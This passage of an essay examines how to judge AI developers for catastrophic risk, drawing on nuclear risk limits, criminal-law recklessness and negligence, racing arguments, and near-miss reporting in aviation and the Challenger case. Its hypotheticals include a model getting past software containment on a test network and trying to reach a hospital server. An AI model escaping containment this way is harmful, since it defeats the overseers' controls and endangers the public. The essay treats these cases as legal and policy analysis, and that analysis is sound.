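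A fixed limit has the advantage of not moving when a company's profits rise. But in Britain, an operator that stays below the limit must still take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable. ONR's numbers have no legal force of their own, and inspectors mainly use them to decide where to concentrate. ONR (2026) explains that the new draft calls them "risk indicators" instead of "numerical targets" to make this clearer.

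American regulators may move the other way. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that the NRC proposed in July to drop a similar principle, "as low as reasonably achievable", from its radiation rules. The NRC considers the principle ambiguous and says its dose limits would stay the same. The complaint has some merit, since people can keep disagreeing about what is reasonable. But if a limit were the only standard, a judge would have to excuse a developer that stayed just below it and refused a precaution that cost nothing.

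ONR's draft also covers an excuse Alder could use, that the danger lasted only a short time. Under the draft, inspectors should not accept short duration as the sole argument for a period of higher risk, and an operator's case should not depend only on averaging the risk over a longer period.

### Refusing to stake everything

Hansson pointed out that small losses average out over many decisions but the largest losses cannot. Some people therefore think that a risk of everyone dying at once needs a stricter rule than a risk of many separate deaths, even when the expected number of deaths is the same.

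William Saunders, who worked on the safety of future AI systems at OpenAI for three years, takes roughly this view. In *Principles for the AGI race*, he considers the physicists who feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He could have accepted the test given overwhelming evidence that it was safe, but he thinks a 1-in-1,000 chance of doom, the same risk as Alder's release, would probably have been too high.

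Others would accept more risk. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI their "Faust parameter". Aaronson's own is 2%, which would be 160 million expected deaths among people alive today. He would accept that risk because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own Faust parameter, but he thinks the current risk is far above it, and that developers have to show that the risk is low before they release a model.

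Aaronson's 2% allowance covers the whole development of AI, so no company may use all of it for one product. Häggström warns that if each new model from each company were allowed a 2% risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after a few dozen releases. If the risks were independent, this would take 35 releases, since 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49. Even at 0.1% per release, 20 releases would use up Aaronson's allowance, and 100 would carry a 9.5% chance of extinction. Anyone who judges a developer against a tolerable total therefore also has to consider how many other developers are adding to the risk.

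### When the probability is tiny

Nobody could obey a rule against taking *any* chance with everyone's lives. Häggström points out that a wrong turn and some chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. Crossing a street therefore has some probability of setting off a global catastrophe, and he guesses that it exceeds 10⁻³⁰, or one in a million trillion trillion.

Expected-value calculations can lead to the same problem. If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of it will outweigh any ordinary benefit. The classic example is Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of infinite happiness is supposed to justify believing in God, whatever one must give up. A developer might say that critics who multiply small probabilities by eight billion deaths are making the same mistake.

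But Hand's formula doesn't go wrong here if it counts only people alive today. With eight billion lives valued at $5 million each, it demands precautions costing up to

- $40 trillion for a 0.1% risk,
- $40 billion for a one-in-a-million risk, and
- about four trillionths of a cent for a risk of 10⁻³⁰.

So it lets everybody cross the street. The one-in-a-million figure is demanding, but a developer could meet it.

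The expected death toll becomes enormous when the calculation includes people who might live in the future. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. Counting them raises the expected toll of a one-in-a-million risk from 8,000 deaths to 10 billion. Under some of Bostrom's estimates that allow for the settlement of space, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ means trillions of expected deaths. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future people but has come to think it an impractical detour, and the danger to people alive now is already enough for his argument.

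Somebody who does count future people can reply that the tiniest chances probably cancel out. Crossing a street might start a war or prevent one, and nobody has any reason to think either is more likely. This reply doesn't help a developer whose engineers can describe how its model might kill people but not how it might save them.

Another solution is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, as ONR's inspectors more or less do below 1 in a million. A developer could exploit this by dividing a project with a 0.1% risk into a thousand steps that each carry a one-in-a-million risk, so a judge would have to apply the cut-off to the whole project.

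Häggström thinks that 8,000 expected deaths should weigh heavily in a decision, but he won't say that they alone make a one-in-a-million risk forbidden. His uncertainty seems sensible, though Alder can't rely on it much to defend a 0.1% risk. That equals the highest annual risk that ONR tolerates for a nuclear worker, and regulators already act on far smaller risks.

### Limits for AI

Nuclear regulators set numerical limits on the chance of deaths, but AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds, which limit what a model may be able to do before the developer must add safeguards or stop. One such threshold might be the ability to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues distinguish these from risk thresholds, which limit how probable and how severe a harm may be. A risk threshold might allow a release to raise the chance of a terrorist getting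 a biological weapon by no more than 0.01%.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues wrote that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the probability and severity of the harm they would accept. At a summit in South Korea that year, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks, but they could define those thresholds by a model's capabilities rather than by the probability and severity of harm.

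Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds were better in principle than capability thresholds. A company that has chosen its limit beforehand can't so easily decide that whatever risk it faces is acceptable. But nobody could estimate the risks reliably, and a company with a limit to meet has a reason to produce low estimates. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those when making decisions. They also thought regulators had a better claim than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

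Capability thresholds were still the usual practice in April 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the field. Such thresholds can make it hard to judge a release. Saunders describes an early OpenAI framework whose highest risk level for biology covered a new threat that "could cause millions of deaths". That level specified the severity but not the probability, so someone judging a release can't use it to tell whether Alder's 0.1% would be too much.

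Ziosi and colleagues give several reasons why the acceptable level of risk remains unsettled. Companies respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. Some say they would stop, while others add safeguards step by step. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should include a safety margin in case a test misses an ability or a safeguard fails, but they often leave it out. They also don't usually explain how to add up different risks. A model with ten separate dangers, each with a 0.09% chance of killing everyone, would meet a 0.1% limit on each danger and still carry a total risk of about 0.9%. In aviation, the regulator, not the manufacturer, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen.

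### The lives that AI might save

Saunders recalls a discussion at OpenAI about whether to rule out releasing a model at the highest risk level. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether releasing one might sometimes be the right thing to do. OpenAI committed to reducing the risk before releasing such a model, but the executive's question deserves an answer.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most detailed case for accepting a large risk. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure their diseases and stop them from ageing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, provided that it doesn't kill everyone at once. If *x*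 is the probability that it does, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%.

Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk. His later models let safety improve over time, and some also allow for people caring less about the distant future or disliking large gambles. In many of these models, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it fully. He also says the results alone don't support any particular policy.

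The simple model still shows how this defence can excuse almost any risk. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If it gave them 10,000 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 99.6%. A developer can therefore justify more danger by promising a better future, so anyone judging the developer has to examine the promise as carefully as the risk.

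If Alder had waited a year to release its model, it would have avoided 7.2 million expected deaths. To justify not waiting, Alder would need evidence that the earlier release would prevent at least 12% of the roughly 62 million deaths that occur in a year. No medicine has ever reduced deaths that fast. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach people all over the world.

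Alder might answer that its model will help build a later one that can cure every disease. Alder would then have to show that delaying this release by a year would delay those cures by a year, and that it couldn't get them by using the model inside a secure laboratory.

Saunders proposes a stricter test. A developer should study the benefits as rigorously as the risks, have independent people review the result, and go ahead only if the benefits are much larger than the harms, perhaps ten times larger, to allow for mistakes. Even preventing every death in the world for a year would not justify Alder's release under that test, because 62 million is less than ten times 7.2 million.

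Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to Bostrom's paper on other grounds. Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, as Bostrom acknowledges, and assumes that people mainly want long and pleasant lives for themselves. Häggström suspects that an average person would find it outrageous to accept even a 1% chance of everybody dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon may offer a patient a very risky operation because the patient can refuse, but Alder would be imposing its risk on eight billion people without asking them.

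Bostrom can answer part of this. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader worried that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speeding up. Bostrom replied that the paper examines one moral perspective on its own, and that he would not endorse that perspective as the whole truth. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it means that Alder can't use the paper as a complete defence of its release.

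Bostrom notes that even among people alive today, the old and sick have more reason to want an early launch, since they may not live to see a later one, while the young and healthy can wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Anyone judging a developer should therefore be wary when its managers say they would take the same risk themselves.

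### A less careful rival

Waiting can also do harm that has nothing to do with medicine. One of the dangers Bostrom lists is that a pause might move the work to less scrupulous developers. Alder could argue in its defence that Birch was about to release a similar model with a 0.5% chance of killing everyone, and that Alder had to release its own first.

For this to work, Alder's release has to make Birch's release less likely. Suppose it lowers the probability of Birch going ahead by *d*. Alder's release reduces the total risk only if

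*d* × 0.5% > 0.1%, so *d* > 20%.

It might do so if Birch would give up after losing its customers, or if the first company to succeed could prevent others from following. If Birch would release its model anyway, Alder has added its own 0.1% to Birch's 0.5%. And if Alder's release makes Birch hurry and skip safety work, Alder has also made Birch more dangerous.

Saunders suggests several kinds of evidence that a developer in this position should have. It should know how far along the rival really is, because a rival that seems close behind may be close only because it copies the leader. It should have some idea of how much worse a victory for the rival would be. It should also have seriously tried something other than racing, such as negotiating, even if it expected to fail.

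Saunders would also require the developer to write down in advance when it would stop. His example is the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined because they feared Hitler would get an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat resigned once it became clear that Germany wouldn't succeed, but the project continued. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt that such a bomb was possible, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

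Without such evidence, any company in the race can use this defence. Birch can say that it had to beat Alder, and the managers of both companies may sincerely believe that theirs is the careful one. If the judge accepts both stories, neither company is held responsible, even though each made the race more dangerous.

Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers' safety frameworks consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds compared with some baseline, and that the baseline is sometimes a competitor's model. Suppose companies take turns releasing models that are each 10% riskier than the last one on the market. Each increase looks small, but after 25 releases the risk is more than ten times what it was at the start. Someone judging these companies can prevent this by comparing each release with a fixed limit as well as with the competition.

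A developer that was right about when its rival would release a model still has to explain the precautions it left out. If Birch was six months from releasing its model, that might excuse Alder for not waiting a full year, but Alder would still have had nearly six months for safety work, and it used none of that time.

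## What the developer knew: recklessness, negligence and honest error

Alder's release broke every limit for the public in the previous section, but how much blame Alder deserves also depends on what it knew. *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard*, an article on criminal law, separates the question of whether someone created a prohibited risk from the question of whether their disregard or inattention was bad enough to deserve a conviction. American statutes usually combine the two.

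### Recklessness and negligence

Under section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and this is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. He is negligent if he should be aware of such a risk, and his failure to notice it is a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take. In both cases the risk must be large enough, there must be no good reason for taking it, and the conduct must fall far below the normal standard. The difference lies in whether the person was aware of the risk. (Negligence in an ordinary lawsuit is easier to prove, because it doesn't require a *gross* deviation.)

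Three versions of Alder's release differ in what the developer knew. In the first, the chief executive reads the engineers' estimate of a 0.1% chance that everyone dies and releases the model anyway. In the second, nobody at Alder has looked for the danger, although two weeks of tests would have revealed it. In the third, Alder has tested the model for a year and had outsiders check the work, and all the evidence indicates a risk below one in a billion. The true danger is discovered only later, in a way that nobody could have anticipated.

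| | Alder read the estimate | Alder never looked | Careful tests missed the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Alder aware of the risk? | Yes | No, but it should have been | No, and nobody could expect it to be |
| Was the risk large enough? | Yes, if 0.1% is enough when everyone could die | Yes, on the same condition | Not on the available evidence |
| Was it unjustified? | Yes, since a year's delay would have removed most of it | Yes, for the same reason | Not on the available evidence |
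| Was there a gross deviation? | Yes, in going ahead | Yes, in failing to test | No |
| Verdict | Reckless | Negligent | Honest error |

The meaning of "substantial" is unclear when the harm is enormous but unlikely. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons, in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, describes two ways of reading it. On the first, the probability must reach a fixed minimum, say 5%, for every kind of harm. Alder would then not be reckless at 0.1%, and nor would a developer who knowingly accepted a 4% chance of killing everyone, or 320 million expected deaths. On the second, the minimum falls as the harm gets graver or the justification gets weaker. A Colorado court took this flexible view in *People v. Hall*, giving the example of a revolver with a single bullet, which poses a substantial risk even though the victim will probably live. Simons finds the drafters'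 commentary unclear and suggests that one solution would be to drop "substantial". The flexible view is clearly better for AI, because under a fixed minimum, some of the worst gambles a developer could take would not count as reckless.

Some people know about a danger but think it is tiny. An earlier section described a chief executive who skimmed the engineers' report on the quick test and concluded that the chance of escape was one in a million. Courts disagree about whether such people are reckless. Simons describes a New York man who thought he had the power to stop people's hearts and stab them without hurting them. He killed somebody with three knives and a hatchet, and an appeals court held that the jury should have been allowed to find him merely negligent. In Texas, a player in a quick-draw contest drew a loaded gun and killed the other player. The court upheld a conviction for reckless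 manslaughter, and seemed to think it irrelevant whether the defendant had considered the risk minimal. The chief executive is at least negligent, because reading the report properly would have corrected the mistake.

### The penalty for looking

Suppose Alder studies its model for a year, publishes the estimate of 0.1% and then releases the model. Birch releases an equally dangerous model without studying it. Alder knew of the risk, so it may be reckless, while Birch is at most negligent. If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness, so Birch may not be guilty of anything. *Operational Agency* (2026) also notes that courts accept a company's internal safety reports as proof of what it knew, so Alder's own study is the best evidence against it.

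Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages frontier developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their models. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies on them to discover those dangers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to evidence from cyber insurance that the findings of investigations are kept secret because they could prove negligence.

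Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents the opposite view, that liability gives companies a financial reason to find and test for risks before release. Both effects are probably real. A company gains from finding a fault that it can repair cheaply, because the repair prevents lawsuits. It gains much less from confirming a danger that it can't remove, if it plans to release the model anyway. Some of the worst dangers of frontier AI may be like this, so liability may give companies the least reason to investigate them.

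Alder was reckless because it went ahead after reading the results of its study, when it could have waited. Studying the model was not itself reckless, and publishing the estimate should even count in Alder's favour, since it gave other people a chance to object. But this reasoning still seems to treat Birch too leniently.

One remedy is the legal doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats somebody who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if he knew it. The Code's version applies to a person who is aware of a "high probability" that the fact exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. Simons thinks this may be incoherent, since a person can hardly believe something is false while thinking it is probably true. The standard is also too strict to cover Birch, whose managers may suspect only a 5% chance that their model could cause a catastrophe. But a prosecutor who needs to prove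 only recklessness can often do without the doctrine, because if Birch's chief executive cancels a test for fear of what it would show, he is already aware of a risk.

A duty to investigate applies even to a company where nobody thought of the danger, while wilful blindness doesn't. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) holds that developers have to test AI agents extensively before release to avoid being negligent, because these systems may be less predictable than other technologies. According to *Operational Agency*, American courts already expect manufacturers to know what an expert would know and treat sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. Under that rule, Birch counts as knowing whatever two weeks of tests would have shown. Skipping the tests can still help Birch in practice, because people who sue it have to show what the tests would have found.

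Ramakrishnan doubts that changing the liability rules can fully solve this problem. He wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly. Birch could then no longer avoid producing the evidence by not investigating.

The law can also treat ignorance as a fault in itself. Under the Code, a court can already find a man reckless if he gets drunk voluntarily and misses a danger he would have noticed sober. A company that disbands its safety team just before a launch has similarly made itself unable to notice danger. If courts applied this rule to every unnoticed danger, they would erase the difference between recklessness and negligence, so judges should reserve the rule for companies that chose to be unable to know.

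Simons asks whether recklessness is always worse than negligence, and whether the Code should add a category such as culpable indifference. Birch's case is a good argument for adding one. Alder spent a year finding out whether its model might kill everyone. Birch also knew that it was building one of the world's most capable AI models, but it didn't spend even two weeks on that question. It isn't obvious that Birch deserves less blame than Alder.

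### What insiders' statements prove

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two people still at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

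These statements are only partial evidence of recklessness because, like the survey figures discussed earlier, they are about AI in general and not about a particular test or release. Simons raises the same difficulty about drivers. Everybody knows that talking on the phone while driving is dangerous, so if general knowledge were enough, nearly all careless driving would be reckless. Somebody could also agree with Hubinger and still sincerely believe that the next release is safe, since most of the danger may come from much more capable future models.

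Specific warnings are much stronger evidence. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes the California case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or threatening about thirty times, and people had repeatedly warned her about them, but she kept walking them without muzzles. The state's highest court held that the murder charge required her to be aware that she was endangering someone's life, and the warnings helped show that she was. The equivalent for a developer would be a memo about the dangers of a particular model. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". An inquiry would need to establish which corners the developer cut and who decided to cut them.

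It also matters who was aware of the danger. Hubinger gave a personal estimate, which doesn't show what the people who approve releases believed. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. This is good evidence that somebody at the top knew of the danger, though it doesn't by itself prove what Amodei believed when he approved an earlier release. paddo goes too far in concluding that the disagreement "was never about the facts", because whether Anthropic's work raises or lowers the total risk is also a disputed question of fact.

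The speakers might not mean what they say. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. That explanation fits Coxon badly, since he gave up his shares in the company to leave. Coxon also said that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. This is only his account of what others told him, but an inquiry could check it against their messages.

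The speakers could also be sincere and wrong. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. This is one guess about how such a system would think, and a lot depends on it. But if the evidence did show the danger to be negligible, an executive who went ahead believing the risk was 10% would have imposed little risk on anybody, while still showing an alarming willingness to gamble.

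The statements make it very hard for Anthropic to claim that no one there had thought of the danger. They also strengthen its duty to investigate, because when a company's head of alignment science publicly gives such a figure, the company has strong reason to find out whether he is right.

### Sincere but mistaken

Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but keep going because they expect no rival to be as responsible. Suppose Alder's managers released their model for this reason, sincerely believing that it lowered the total risk, and were wrong. (The previous section discussed when such an argument is sound.)

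Managers' sincerity alone doesn't clear them of recklessness. Simons reads the drafters' commentary as requiring a reckless person to be aware that the risk is substantial, but not that it is unjustifiable. The legal scholar Joshua Dressler would instead require proof that the person realised the risk was very probably unjustifiable. Under his rule, managers would be harder to convict the surer they were of their own virtue, which seems a poor result.

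Knowingly taking a large risk isn't always reckless. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's chief drafter as saying that people, such as surgeons, may create even substantial risks for a proper purpose. Alder's managers would say that they are like the surgeon and that the alternative was worse.

A judge should therefore ask whether the developers were wrong about values or about facts. If they thought that releasing the model a year earlier was worth 7.2 million expected deaths, their values were wrong, and that does not excuse them. If they thought that Birch was about to release something much more dangerous, they were wrong about a fact, and honest mistakes of fact often excuse people.

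The Code's rule on choices between evils is roughly that a person may do what they believe necessary to avoid a greater harm. But somebody who was negligent in judging the necessity loses this defence against a charge of negligence, and somebody who was reckless in judging it loses the defence against a charge of recklessness too. Alder's managers would thus be reckless if they knew their evidence about Birch was poor and went ahead anyway, and negligent if they should have checked it and didn't. If they had investigated thoroughly and Birch had fooled them, they would be blameless for the mistake.

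The managers' own interests affect how much checking is reasonable. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. A belief may still be true when the people who hold it profit from it, but a careful person would ask somebody with nothing to gain to check it.

Critics of the AI industry disagree about how to treat its ordinary employees. Some want to stigmatise and ostracise people who work on advanced AI. They argue that these people can't claim ignorance, because most have heard the warnings, sometimes from their own chief executives, and that high pay helps them ignore their doubts. Other critics would condemn the work but hesitate to call the workers evil, because doing so cuts off communication and is hard to take back if it's wrong.

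One Anthropic employee, who works on making models more capable, objected to judging people by beliefs about AI's danger that those people don't hold. The employee thought the work reduced the risk of human extinction overall, but put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at about 25%. The employee still accepted that critics could reasonably accuse many people in the industry of something like negligence or wilful ignorance.

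The employee can give the 25% estimate without admitting recklessness, because a large risk can be worth taking to avoid a larger one. But a risk that large does mean the employee should keep looking for evidence and be ready to stop. Negligence is often a fairer accusation than evil, since it applies to people who hold a convenient belief and have never examined it. General stigma would fall equally on people who have examined their beliefs. It would also give people like Hubinger a reason to keep their estimates to themselves, which is another way of penalizing reexamination.

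### When nobody has the whole picture

So far we have treated Alder as a single person. Now suppose that one engineer knows the new model can steal passwords, another knows that the test network has a forgotten connection to the internet, and the chief executive knows neither fact. Anyone who knew both facts would have seen the danger, which raises the question of whether Alder, as a company, knew about it.

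A judge could add together everything that Alder's employees knew, which would stop a company from avoiding knowledge by keeping its departments apart. But recklessness means consciously disregarding a risk, and nobody at Alder was conscious of this one. The combined knowledge supports a finding of negligence much better, because a reasonable company would have made it somebody's job to put the two facts together before the test.

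For most of the crimes that the Code itself defines, a company is guilty only if its board or a senior manager ordered, committed or "recklessly tolerated" the offence. This protects a company from conviction for what a junior employee did against orders, but it also rewards managers who make sure that bad news never reaches them. A judge could still hold that a board recklessly tolerated what followed if it knew warnings were getting lost and did nothing.

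Prosecutors have had little success with such cases. According to Just Security, Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. The prosecutors argued that executives had known about the flaw and ignored it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, but not the car company or its engineers. If prosecutors did the same after an AI accident, the engineer who started the test might take all the criminal blame for a decision that executives had made months before.

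Blaming one person more doesn't require blaming another less. An executive who reads the 0.1% estimate and orders the release is reckless, and acting for the company is no excuse, because under the Code people are as responsible for what they do in a company's name as for what they do in their own. A safety researcher who reported the figure but was overruled is much less blameworthy, unless he softened the report to please his managers or signed a statement that the model was safe. An engineer who built one harmless-looking component may have had no reason for alarm. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, the people with the most power to stop a release are also the most aware of the danger, and they should bear most of the blame.

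## Near-misses: when to blame and when to protect the report

Investigators can examine what Alder knew only if they learn that an incident occurred. A disaster is hard to miss, but the only people who know about a near-miss may be the developer's own employees. If they expect punishment, they have a reason not to report it. Judging risks strictly may therefore lead people to report fewer of them.

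### Safeguards and luck

Suppose Alder tests another model behind two barriers. Software keeps the model inside the test network, and a separate device cuts the connection if anything gets past the software. The model gets past the software, and the device cuts the connection within a second, as it has in every drill. Now suppose Alder never bought the device. The model gets out and tries to reach a hospital's server, but the server happens to be down for repairs, so the model gets no further.

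People who work in safety often call both events near-misses, and nobody gets hurt in either. But the results would differ if the same escape happened many times. If the device fails once in 1,000 times and a full escape would kill 40,000 people, each escape past the software would cause 40 deaths on average. With no device and a server that is down one day in 50, the average would be 39,200. Alder can take credit for the device, because it tested the device and counted on it when approving the test, but not for the repairs.

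A careful developer plans for failures, so its safeguards will sometimes have to stop something. When only luck stops an escape, nothing the developer did prevented it, which is strong evidence that the developer handled the risk badly. It isn't proof, because Alder may have had excellent reasons to think the model couldn't get out. Even though the device worked, the software's failure is worrying. If Alder had relied on three barriers and only the last one held, it should count two failures.

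An escape that luck stops can teach a regulator as much as a disaster. The regulator in the first section gave even odds to a 1% risk and a one-in-a-million risk. If the model escapes and only the repairs save the hospitals, the probability that the true figure is 1% becomes

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.000001) ≈ 99.99%.

The regulator would have learned the same thing from 40,000 deaths, because the chance of the server being down is the same whichever figure is true and so drops out of the calculation. But a regulator who records the test as a success because nobody got hurt ends up at 49.7%.

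### Why people feel safer afterwards

Many people record such events as successes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. In the story, which Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen later described in *Harvard Business Review*, the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project was short of time, skipped a peer review and did not investigate a possible design flaw. In the near-miss version, the flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft could still send its data because of where the sun happened to be.

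Participants rated the manager about as well after the near-miss as after the success, but their ratings after the failure were significantly different. This is worse than the outcome bias in the surgeon experiment, because the near-miss showed that the flaw was real and participants still didn't hold it against the manager.

Dillon and Tinsley then had people choose between a safer and a riskier option. Everybody saw the same data on failures, but only some participants read an extra paragraph about earlier near-misses, as the online supplement shows. Those who read it were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt less worried by the probability of failure, but they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of it. So we can't easily defend their choice by saying that a run of lucky escapes is some evidence that the danger is small.

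The effect depends on how people interpret the event. In experiments that Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin published in 2012, on hazards including hurricanes and oil drilling, people took more risks if they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, reports that people are much more likely to find near-misses reassuring than alarming. The researchers call the reassuring kind "resilient", a confusing name because the people involved may only have been lucky.

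A developer's board is likely to make the same mistake. Tinsley blames poor leadership for some failures to learn from near-misses but thinks more basic psychology also contributes, so replacing the leaders may not be enough.

### The damaged seals on the space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets because its rubber seals, called O-rings, failed. According to Motherboard's *How mistakes were made*, managers had known about a problem with the O-rings since 1977, and engineers had found damaged seals after earlier launches. Managers at NASA and at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, filed the problem as "an acceptable flight risk" and did not redesign the part.

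The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how careful people came to accept this. The first damaged ring surprised engineers because the design allowed for no damage. They studied it, concluded that a ring could lose more rubber than that and still seal, and let the shuttle fly again. They then compared later damage with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She argues that managers followed NASA's procedures and believed the shuttle was safe to fly, and she rejects the popular story that they knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule.

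Each joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets had a second ring in case the first one leaked, so every flight that came back with a damaged ring could look like evidence that the safeguard worked. But cold weather stiffened both rings, so it could disable both at once. Anyone who credits a safeguard with stopping an accident should check whether it could have failed for the same reason as the part it backed up.

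The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that it would be colder than at any earlier launch and advised waiting. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. If Vaughan is right, the people who accepted the early damage weren't reckless, because they were unaware of a serious risk. The managers who overruled a specific warning are harder to excuse, although Vaughan thinks they too were applying their organisation's usual standards of evidence.

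Punishing the engineers who first reported the damage to the rings would have been a bad idea. NASA knew about the damage only because people inspected the boosters after each flight and wrote down what they found.

### The price of punishing

Suppose a regulator fines any developer $100 million for a near-miss in which only luck prevented harm. Developers will take fewer risks of that kind. But if outsiders discover only one in five of the near-misses that developers hide, a developer that reports a near-miss pays $100 million, while one that stays silent pays $20 million on average.

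Let *r* be the fine for a near-miss that the developer reports, *h* the fine for one that it hides, and *q* the probability that outsiders discover a hidden one. Reporting is then cheaper only if

*r* < *q* × *h*.

With *q* at one in five, the regulator can raise the fine for hiding above $500 million or lower the fine for reporting below $20 million. But a lower fine for reporting discourages fewer gambles, and a higher fine for hiding does little to deter a company that couldn't pay it. The regulator can also try to increase *q* by sending inspectors or making it safe for employees to talk. Even if the fines favor reporting, a company may still hide a near-miss because it fears lawsuits, bad publicity or rivals learning from its mistakes. None of these measures helps with near-misses that the company never noticed because it wasn't looking.

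### What pilots get for reporting

American aviation regulators dealt with the problem mainly by making it less risky for people to report. AOPA's *NASA ASRS reports*, a guide from a pilots' association, describes how the investigation of a 1974 airline crash found that people in aviation were not sharing information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon handed the reports to NASA, because people would speak more freely to an agency that could not punish them. NASA runs the programme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

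Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anybody else may report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two separate protections. One covers the report. NASA removes the names of the reporter and everyone else involved, and the FAA may not use the report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone. The other covers the reporter. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still find that a pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that

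- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the past five years; and
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have become aware of it.

These protections seem to encourage reporting, since AOPA notes that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver. The FAA states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. NASA also bars the system's analysts from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

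One of the exclusions applied to a pilot named Simmons, who lost the waiver for intentionally flying into weather that requires flying by instruments, according to Shackelford's *Intentional operation of aircraft into IMC negates sanction waiver*, a law firm article. NASA also passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to accident investigators, without removing the names.

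The FAA can deny protection to a pilot who has an accident without thinking that she is guiltier than one who lands safely. Investigators will hear about a crash anyway, so they don't need to offer anything in return for the information. This reason still applies if two pilots make the same innocent mistake, and one lands safely, files a report and keeps her licence while the other damages the plane and gets no protection. Someone who thinks that outcomes add nothing to blame might object to that difference, because it looks like a clear case of resultant luck, but it can be justified without blaming one pilot more.

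### Errors, habits and recklessness

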